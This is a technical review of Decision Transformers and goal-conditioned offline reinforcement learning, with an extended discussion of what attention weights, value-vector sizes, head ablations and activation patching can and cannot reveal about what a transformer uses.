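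### Attention to the target in a path-finding model

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* uses a one-layer transformer whose attention to a goal can be measured directly. The model finds paths through a graph of 100 nodes, each represented by one token. Its input lists the source, the target and the path so far, and it predicts the next node.

The attention weight on the target peaked early and then declined under supervised training, but rose above 95% under Q-learning. The paper suggests that the supervised model began to overfit to its random-walk paths and developed other ways to predict the next node. Q-learning started from a supervised model, rewarded reaching the target and penalised moves between unconnected nodes. The weight also rose under policy gradient training, which makes choices that led to success more likely.

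These weights are easier to interpret than those in a deeper model. With one layer, no other position can collect information about the target and pass it on, so the target affects the prediction only through the weight on its own token. The current node is already in the residual stream. A simplified version of the model, with all attention fixed on the target, gives each possible next node $k$ the score

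$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{\text{current},\,k} + W^V_{\text{target},\,k}$$

where $W^M$ comes from the feed-forward network and $W^V$ from attention. After Q-learning, the sum is 1 if $k$ is connected to the current node and leads to the target, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. Attention thus supplies the information about which nodes lead to the target, and the feed-forward network supplies the connections.

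Several differences limit the comparison between this model and a Decision Transformer. A Decision Transformer's input has returns and separate action tokens, while in the graph task the next node is both the action and the next state. The Decision Transformer's usual three layers also allow information about the goal to travel through intermediate tokens. The target in the graph task stays visible at a fixed position, whereas the requested return changes and eventually leaves the window. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded actions, so the supervised result is the relevant one. The 95% figure comes from a different method that also generates new paths during training.

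Even in the graph task, Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero when the only reward was for completing a valid path.

### Goals reached by luck

A model can attend fully to its goal and still choose badly if the recorded successes were lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is also a gamble, though it never pays exactly 1. A model that learns to predict actions from returns follows

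$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. For a requested return of 1, the gamble that sometimes pays 1 gets a probability of

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1/2}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and the safe action gets the other two thirds. The average return is $\frac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \frac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17$, although the safe action would have earned exactly what the person requested. More data does not help, because selecting the episodes that paid 1 removes every losing gamble.

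Conditioning on goal states has the same problem. Suppose a slippery shortcut reaches C3 20% of the time, a safe route always reaches it, and the recorded agents took the shortcut in 90% of episodes. Of the episodes that ended at C3, 64% used the shortcut. A policy cloned from those episodes reaches C3 only 49% of the time.

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when a goal $z$ that occurs in the data is one the cloned policy can reach every time. Knowing that the episode achieved $z$ must not change the probabilities of the next state:

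$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

The shortcut breaks this condition because the agent never slipped in the episodes that reached C3. The proposed remedy is to group trajectories so that the group carries no information about chance events, then condition the model on each group's average return. In the gambling task, this raised the average return from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.

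On 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the remedy scored 0.81 and Paster and colleagues' ordinary Decision Transformer scored 0.57. Wang and colleagues used the same dataset, but their ordinary Decision Transformer scored 0.93. They do not discuss the difference. Their model always takes the most probable action, which may explain part of the gap. In the gambling example, that rule alone would choose the safe action every time.

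The rule does not work in general. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. When the chance of luck is 1%, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever produces a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets an average return of 0.01.

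They also prove a guarantee for return-conditioned policies, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. It has three conditions:

1. From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. At each step, the next state or reward differs from a fixed outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. The request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

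For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the requested return is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 steps, the bound on the shortfall is 4.8, out of a maximum return of 20. With 1,000 steps it is 12,000, far above the maximum return of 1,000, so it guarantees nothing. If the environment is deterministic, except possibly for its starting state, the shortfall is zero, and conditioning on the best achievable return produces an optimal policy.

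### Goals missing from the data

Even in a deterministic environment, the data must contain the requested outcome, and this condition can be just as hard to satisfy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with four states in which the only useful requests are for returns above half the episode length. When episodes last 20 steps, fewer than one in ten billion recorded episodes has such a return. Methods that learn the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they need examples of the steps, not of a whole successful episode.

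Hindsight goals can help when returns are uninformative. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, an agent received a reward of 1 per step inside a central region and −1 per step in a ring around it. Random walks that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were rare and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve them. Labelling the same walks with the positions they reached would have made every visit to the centre an example of how to get there.

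Hindsight labelling with positions still leaves some pairs of state and goal out of the training data. If one episode goes from A1 to B2 and another from B2 to C3, it never pairs A1 with the goal C3. The graph study proves, in its setting, that when a combination of current node and target never occurs in the data, every possible prediction for it fits the supervised training objective equally well. Attention can still retrieve the target, but training has not determined how the model uses it to make a prediction.

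A model may still succeed by generalising from similar goals. Emmons and colleagues trained a network that scored 58.1 and 67.3 on the two medium AntMaze datasets, which require combining parts of different trajectories. They suggest that spatial information in the goal helps, since nearby coordinates often require similar actions. Arbitrary node labels in a graph don't provide this information.

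Generalisation across returns often fails near the edge of the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance followed the requested return up to about the highest recorded return, then dropped sharply. Generalisation can also fail in gaps within the recorded range. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, which has two clusters of returns, Emmons and colleagues' network scored about 70 when they requested 100 and about 105 when they requested 110, but it could not produce the scores in between. That network receives the requested return together with the state, so weak attention to the return cannot be the cause.

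## What attention weights can and cannot show about what a model uses

An attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector that the token supplies or what later layers do with the result. A Decision Transformer can therefore attend fully to the requested return and still barely follow it. A plain feed-forward network can also follow the requested return without using attention.

### Weight and contribution

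Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij} v_j$, its attention weight times its value vector, to a head's output at position $i$. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the previous action, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on the latest return, whose value vector has length 5. The action then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the return one of length 0.5. A reader who saw only the attention map would think the head mainly uses the action, although the return's contribution is more than five times as large.

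Weights also matter less when the tokens supply similar values. In a steady gait, a robot's state changes little from one timestep to the next. If one entry of the value vector is 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 for the last three states, attending only to the latest gives 1.04 and attending equally to all three gives 1.02. More generally, if every value vector lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some common vector $\bar v$, two sets of weights $A$ and $B$ over the same tokens satisfy

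$$\left\lVert \sum_j A_j v_j - \sum_j B_j v_j \right\rVert = \left\lVert \sum_j (A_j - B_j)(v_j - \bar v) \right\rVert \le 2\varepsilon$$

If states have nearly the same value vector, a head that attends to recent states and one that spreads its weight over many states can have almost the same effect, because both sets of weights sum to 1. Moving weight from states to returns can change the output more, since their value vectors need not be alike.

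Similar attention weights can also accompany different behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested language models on instructions not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal and cautions against treating them as a direct indicator of information use. Its figures are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still have differed between successes and failures.

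### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions developed around text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and keep a running summary. A single attention layer then averages the summaries from all positions, and the model classifies the text from that average.

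They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1. Removing one word at a time and measuring the change in the prediction gave similarly weak correlations. In a simpler model that did not mix neighbouring words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Mixing therefore seems to cause part of the mismatch, as it does in the later layers of a transformer.

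Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found some. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave the same score of 0.01, so highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

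One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling the weights changed many of the model's positive predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify the disease, so the model depends on attending to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search picks substitute attention weights separately for each text. In a real model, the same trained parameters compute the weights for every text, so the search does not show that any model would produce the substitutes. They also argued that finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

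They therefore trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the first's. They also trained a version with its attention weights fixed to be uniform. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Trained to attend differently |
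|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |

On two news datasets, uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets from the rest of their study, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The last column supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that the same parameters can classify just as well with very different attention.

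In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave an LSTM's learned attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without seeing its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with uniform weights. With weights from a model trained to attend differently, it scored only 0.700. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words matter that was useful outside the LSTM. On the anaemia task, however, the LSTM's weights and those from the differently trained model worked equally well.

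The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, and that in LSTMs the weights often rank the importance of inputs poorly. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention can still reflect something real about the task, provided the model needs attention. Neither result justifies presenting one attention map as the only account of a decision.

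A related test counted how many words had to be removed before the model changed its decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) attributes the test to Serrano and Smith, who found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked words better than the weight alone. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight.

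### Measuring the size of what each token adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned the distinction between weight and contribution into a measure. With $W_O$ for the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, the size of token $j$'s contribution to position $i$ is

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert$$

Across 992 Wikipedia passages given to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the length of the transformed vector $W_O v_j$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean within a head. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with the same attention weight could add vectors whose lengths differed by a factor of about 13.

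The largest corrections concerned the marker that separates two passages. Earlier studies had found that this marker receives a lot of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it generally contributed little, because the heads that attended to it most tended to have the shortest vectors for it. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker and −0.06 for ordinary words. This is the same pattern as an attention sink with a small value vector.

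BERT also appears to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than less attention. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so an attention map of BERT would not show this filtering.

For a Decision Transformer, the measure would show whether a return with little attention makes up for it with a long value vector. It would not show whether the contribution changes the action. Two tokens can add large vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, or a vector can point in a direction that the output layer ignores. If the model chooses among discrete actions and has no normalisation before its output, the contribution of a last-layer head to one action's score is

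$$A_{ij}\; u_a \cdot W_O v_j$$

where $u_a$ is the row of the output matrix for action $a$. This number has a sign, so opposing contributions remain visible. It still covers only the direct route, because a feed-forward network may also transform the vector before the output.

### Accurate models with uninformative maps

Vectors that cancel are central to a mathematical argument against reading attention maps in isolation. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that read strings of brackets. After `[()`, the only closing bracket that can come next is `]`. An intuitive way to predict it is to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier work had reported attention maps with this pattern.

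Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can make perfect predictions without such a map. They assumed that the first layer's output identifies each bracket's type and depth of nesting. A matched pair has no influence on what may follow, so its two contributions should cancel in the second layer. Let $s_{io}$ and $s_{ic}$ be the scores that position $i$ gives to an opening bracket and its partner. Cancellation requires

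$$e^{s_{io}}\, v_o + e^{s_{ic}}\, v_c = 0$$

If the difference $s_{io} - s_{ic}$ is the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair, the model can give the two value vectors opposite directions and lengths that make their weighted contributions always cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. Uniform attention satisfies it because the difference is always zero. In `[()`, all three brackets then receive the same weight, but the round brackets cancel and the square bracket remains. The value vectors therefore determine which bracket's information reaches the feed-forward network.

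The proof relies on a particular form of normalisation and allows a large feed-forward network after the attention. Wen and colleagues trained many two-layer models to test whether ordinary training leads to similar solutions. The models they show all reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention maps varied widely and typically did not follow the intuitive pattern. Models whose attention was closer to balanced generalised better, and adding a penalty for imbalance improved predictions on longer strings.

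These results show that an accurate model can have an uninformative attention map, even on a simple task with a known solution. We therefore cannot conclude from uniform attention alone that a head is not selecting information. The results do not show that maps are always uninformative, or that a similar calculation underlies the near-uniform map of a Decision Transformer on Walker2d.

Training can also produce clearer maps. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two language models with a penalty on every connection between tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, fewer than one per row of the map on average, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44%, with a similarly small increase in loss. Explaining how the sparse models performed particular tasks then required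 far fewer heads.

The experiment shows that good predictions don't require dense attention. It doesn't show that the other connections were useless in the original model, because the penalty changed the models and they may have learned to do the same work in a new way. Finding out which connections the original model relied on requires changing that model itself.

### What removing heads can establish

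Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments of this kind in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They argue that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires intervention. Their history of the method needs some care because they wrongly credit Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper with validating attention by removing heads. The studies they cite still raise several problems that also apply to Decision Transformers.

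Removing one head at a time can make an important function look unimportant. Most of BERT's 144 heads made little difference when researchers removed them individually. If two heads do the same job, the model can lose either without much effect but not both. Some heads also take over only after another has been removed, which makes the model look more redundant than it is in normal operation. The ViZDoom heads that attend to nearly the same states would therefore need testing in groups as well as individually.

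A large effect from removing a head can also be misleading. Setting the head's output to zero may give later layers an input unlike any in training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to what the head normally does. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs reduces this problem. Sometimes removing a head improves performance because the head was suppressing the correct answer.

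A head may also do different jobs in different contexts. Removing it then shows that it matters but not which job was responsible, and its measured importance can change with the dataset or the performance measure. Kadem and Zheng add that most such experiments test whether a part is necessary. Testing whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour requires a different experiment, such as keeping that part and removing the rest.

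### Moving attention layers between robots

One unusual intervention on Decision Transformers replaces a model's attention with attention trained for another robot. In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) trained separate models, each the same size as the original locomotion model, on expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The three robots have different states and actions, so each model kept its own input and output layers.

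Lawson and Qureshi copied one layer at a time from one model into another, for all six ordered pairs of robots, and averaged the return over 25 episodes for each. Replacing the attention parameters at any depth with those from another robot's model reduced the return little or not at all. Replacing the parameters of a feed-forward network reduced it more. When they replaced the attention parameters of all three layers at once, exchanges between HalfCheetah and Walker2d caused no loss, while exchanges that involved Hopper worked less well.

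The feed-forward networks are larger, which may explain part of the difference. Attention accounts for only a third of the roughly 596,000 parameters in the three layers. But the full transformer contains something specific to each robot. When the HalfCheetah model was given Hopper's entire transformer and only its input and output layers were retrained, it reached 3% of its original return. The Hopper model reached 48% with HalfCheetah's transformer.

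The exchange may have succeeded because the models had learned similar attention. Lawson and Qureshi tested this by replacing the attention parameters with random numbers, and by removing attention so that information passed only through the residual stream. The table gives normalised scores.

| Training data | Robot | Original | Random attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | HalfCheetah | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
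| Expert | Hopper | 108.8 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Expert | Walker2d | 109.4 | 109.7 | 109.8 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 40.4 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Medium | Hopper | 76.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 75.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 88.6 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 108.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 109.4 | 84.6 | 86.9 |

The expert models for HalfCheetah and Walker2d did just as well without any attention. Exchanging attention between them therefore could not have lowered their scores, so the exchange is almost no evidence of whether their attention was similar. An attention map from either model might show clear stripes or a strong recency bias, but this result suggests the pattern would not affect the score.

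Hopper is a better test because its performance depends on its attention. When Lawson and Qureshi averaged the attention parameters of the Hopper and HalfCheetah models, Hopper kept 79% of its return, compared with 62% when its attention was random. The two models may therefore share some of the attention that Hopper depends on. But half of the average comes from Hopper's own parameters, which could also explain the difference. After Lawson and Qureshi retrained the rest of each model around the shared attention, both models recovered their full returns.

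On the medium-expert data, removing attention lowered the HalfCheetah score from 88.6 to 41.5, almost exactly the score of a model trained on medium data alone. This suggests that attention helps the model identify which of the dataset's two policies to imitate, since without it the model has little besides the current state to go on. When all the data come from one policy, there is no need to distinguish between policies, and removing attention does not lower the scores on HalfCheetah or Walker2d. The test cannot separate the effect of the return from that of the history, because removing attention cuts off both.

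The drops in Hopper scores on data from a single policy are harder to explain. The model's feed-forward networks were trained to work with the output of attention, so they may fail without it even if a model trained without attention would do well. Training a Hopper model without attention from the start, as Kim and colleagues did for HalfCheetah, would settle the question. Lawson and Qureshi also give only one score per condition, without a spread, but the scores with random attention and with no attention agree closely, so chance is unlikely to explain the large drops.

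### Adding a bias towards actions

*Mental Accounts for Actions* instead changed attention while the model was learning. Its starting point was an Online Decision Transformer, which first learns from recorded data and then continues training on its own experience. The modified model sorts actions into 27 groups and keeps a running score for each group, called its attraction:

$$A_\ell(t) = (1 - 0.05)\, A_\ell(t-1) + 0.8\, \tilde r_t \quad \text{if the action belongs to group } \ell$$

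Here $\tilde r_t$ is a centred and clipped reward. The attractions of the other groups only decay. The model multiplies an action's attraction by 0.05 and adds the result to the attention score of its token, so actions from groups that have recently earned high rewards receive more weight. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an attraction cannot exceed 16. The added score is then at most 0.8, which can increase a token's weight by a factor of about 2.2 relative to an unbiased token.

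The paper compared the two models over three random seeds, averaging across the checkpoints of the online phase.

| | Hopper, medium, unmodified | Hopper, medium, with bias | Walker2d, medium-replay, unmodified | Walker2d, medium-replay, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1,254.8 | 1,343.9 | 82.4 | 167.1 |
| Spread of returns | 403.3 | 307.9 | 57.4 | 155.3 |
| Episode length | 629.0 | 680.6 | 87.4 | 134.5 |

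On Hopper, the return rose by 7% and became less variable. On Walker2d, it doubled, but its spread nearly tripled. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, so both Walker2d agents usually fell early, and even the one with the doubled return walked poorly. The paper attributes the instability to reinforcing common actions too much.

These results show that a modest change to the attention scores can alter learning, but they don't establish that Decision Transformers normally attend too little to actions. The attractions also add new information, a record of which actions have recently earned reward. A comparison with a constant bias on all action tokens would have separated the effect of attending to actions from the effect of that record, but the paper doesn't report one.

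### How a requested return changes a choice

In small grid worlds, researchers can trace a decision through the whole network. Joseph Bloom first did this with a model that has one layer, two heads and a context of a single timestep. Its input is just a return token and a state token. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It earns a positive reward for reaching a green square and −1 for hitting a wall or one of several moving obstacles.

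An agent asked for a return of 0.9 should head for the goal and avoid obstacles, while one asked for −1 should avoid the goal and hit an obstacle. The trained model followed requests only roughly. A request for 0.3 produced a return nearer 0.8, but the model's behaviour differed clearly between the two extremes.

#### Attributing the scores

Bloom removed the normalisation steps, so the final vector at the state token is a plain sum. The model's preference for moving forward over turning right then splits exactly into one term for each component. Leaving out constants,

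$$\text{score}_F - \text{score}_R = (u_F - u_R) \cdot (x^s + o_0 + o_1 + m)$$

where $x^s$ is the embedded state, $o_0$ and $o_1$ are the outputs of the two heads, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward network. A positive term favours moving forward.

The state's own term already accounts for much of the model's output. Bloom used two entries of the embedding, one for the type of object and one for its colour, to estimate the effect of the square directly in front of the agent.

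| Square ahead | Effect on the preference for moving forward |
|---|---|
| Empty | +0.27 |
| Obstacle | +0.14 |
| Goal | +1.42 |
| Wall | −3.17 |

The agent can therefore avoid walls without any attention. The table also shows an unintended effect of the input format, which stored each object as a number. The goal was 8 and an obstacle was 6, so an obstacle contributed three quarters as much as a goal to the linear embedding. Other squares in view also contribute to the state's effect, so the estimate covers only part of it.

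#### Removing the heads

Bloom next replaced each component's output with its average and watched the agent. With head 0's output replaced, an agent with a requested return of −1 entered the goal from above, which it normally avoided. With head 1's output replaced, an agent with a requested return of 0.9 walked into obstacles. Replacing the feed-forward network's output made an agent with a requested return of −1 approach the goal from the left.

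Avoiding the goal thus depended on different components for different directions of approach. A score averaged over many episodes could have missed this, because each component matters only in certain situations.

#### Combining weights and values

At the state token, a head can attend to only two tokens, the return and the state, so one number describes its attention weights. If $A_R$ is the weight on the return, the head outputs $A_R v_R + (1 - A_R)\, v_s$. When the square ahead is empty, head 1 attends more to the return, which favours moving forward if the requested return is high. When the square contains anything else, head 1 attends more to the state. This weakens the return's effect, and the value vector of a state with an obstacle ahead lowers the score for moving forward. The feed-forward network then strengthens the effect.

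This explanation needs both the attention weights and the values. An attention map alone would show more attention to the state when an obstacle is near, but not whether that attention makes the agent stop or advance. Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept and had adjusted the training to make the model easier to interpret. The model had only one timestep of context, so the analysis doesn't show how a Decision Transformer uses memory.

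### How a remembered instruction reaches the action

Bloom's second study, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, used a memory task. At the start of an episode, the agent sees either a key or a ball. It then walks down a corridor that has a key on one side of the far end and a ball on the other, and must choose the same kind of object it saw at the start. The model has three layers with eight heads each and takes up to nine timesteps as input. It was trained on 24,000 episodes played by another agent, which chose its actions much more randomly in two thirds of the episodes than in the rest.

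The attention maps suggested where the model might read the instruction. In one head of the first layer, state and action tokens attended to the starting state, the only visible state that contained the instruction, but return tokens did not. Changing the requested return from 0.90 to 0 made later return and action tokens attend to one particular return, while state tokens still attended to the starting state. Since the model predicts its action from the state token, the most striking change in the map was in rows that could affect the action only through a later layer.

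Bloom then tested the route with activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another. The original run contained a key as the instruction, and the changed run contained a ball in its place. In the original, the model was almost undecided at the end of the corridor, with a difference of −0.066 between the scores for left and right. With the ball, the difference was −8.275, a strong preference for right. After copying one vector from the original run into the changed one, the share of the original result that returns is

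$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{changed}}{\text{original} - \text{changed}}$$

For example, if a copied vector moved the difference from −8.275 to −2.1, the share would be about 0.75. A high share at a given position and layer means that the information distinguishing a key from a ball is present there and affects the choice.

The patching results showed that this information moved from the starting state to the current state, four timesteps later, without passing through the tokens in between. The attention map had shown attention to the same starting state, and together the two findings are much stronger evidence than the map alone. But both come from one model in one situation, and Bloom did not identify all the heads responsible for the transfer.

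Tracing the requested return was harder. The same return appears at every timestep in this task, so Bloom changed every copy, since changing only one would create an input unlike the training data. The second layer's feed-forward network then restored 0.87 of the original result, while the third layer's restored nothing. Bloom found this strange and suspected a mistake.

The agent's behaviour also makes it harder to judge what it remembers. In one of the four arrangements, when the requested return was high, the agent hesitated at the end of the corridor, turned round to look at the instruction again, and then chose correctly. When the requested return was 0, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time in the same arrangement. The agent therefore seems to have had the information it needed to tell the objects apart, even though it looked again when the requested return was high.

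### A procedure for testing an attention map

If a trained Hopper model attends strongly to older returns-to-go, the following steps test whether it uses them.

1. **Compare with an untrained model.** If the trained model's attention to older returns falls within the range of several untrained copies, there is no learned preference to explain.

2. **Weight by value size.** Multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the token adds to the residual stream. Where the output layer allows it, also calculate how far that vector raises or lowers the score of each action. Older returns with high weights and tiny contributions may be serving as a sink. If their vectors are nearly the same as the latest return's, the head could attend to the latest return alone and pass on almost the same information.

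3. **Intervene.** Replace the older returns with those from another episode that had a similar latest return, and make the same kind of replacement at tokens with less attention as a control. Measure both the change in the predicted action and the score over complete episodes, because a small change in action may be harmless or may cause a fall. Hiding the tokens during training tests something else, namely whether a model can learn to do without them. If several heads attend to the older returns, test them together as well as one at a time.

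4. **Repeat over seeds and tasks.** Train several models that differ only in their random seed. If their maps differ while their scores and responses to the intervention agree, the particular pattern is not necessary for the behaviour. The tasks should include data from one policy and from several, since removing attention left HalfCheetah's score unchanged on expert data and halved it on medium-expert. They should also include one in which the agent must remember an event, because success on Hopper cannot show whether older tokens would matter there.
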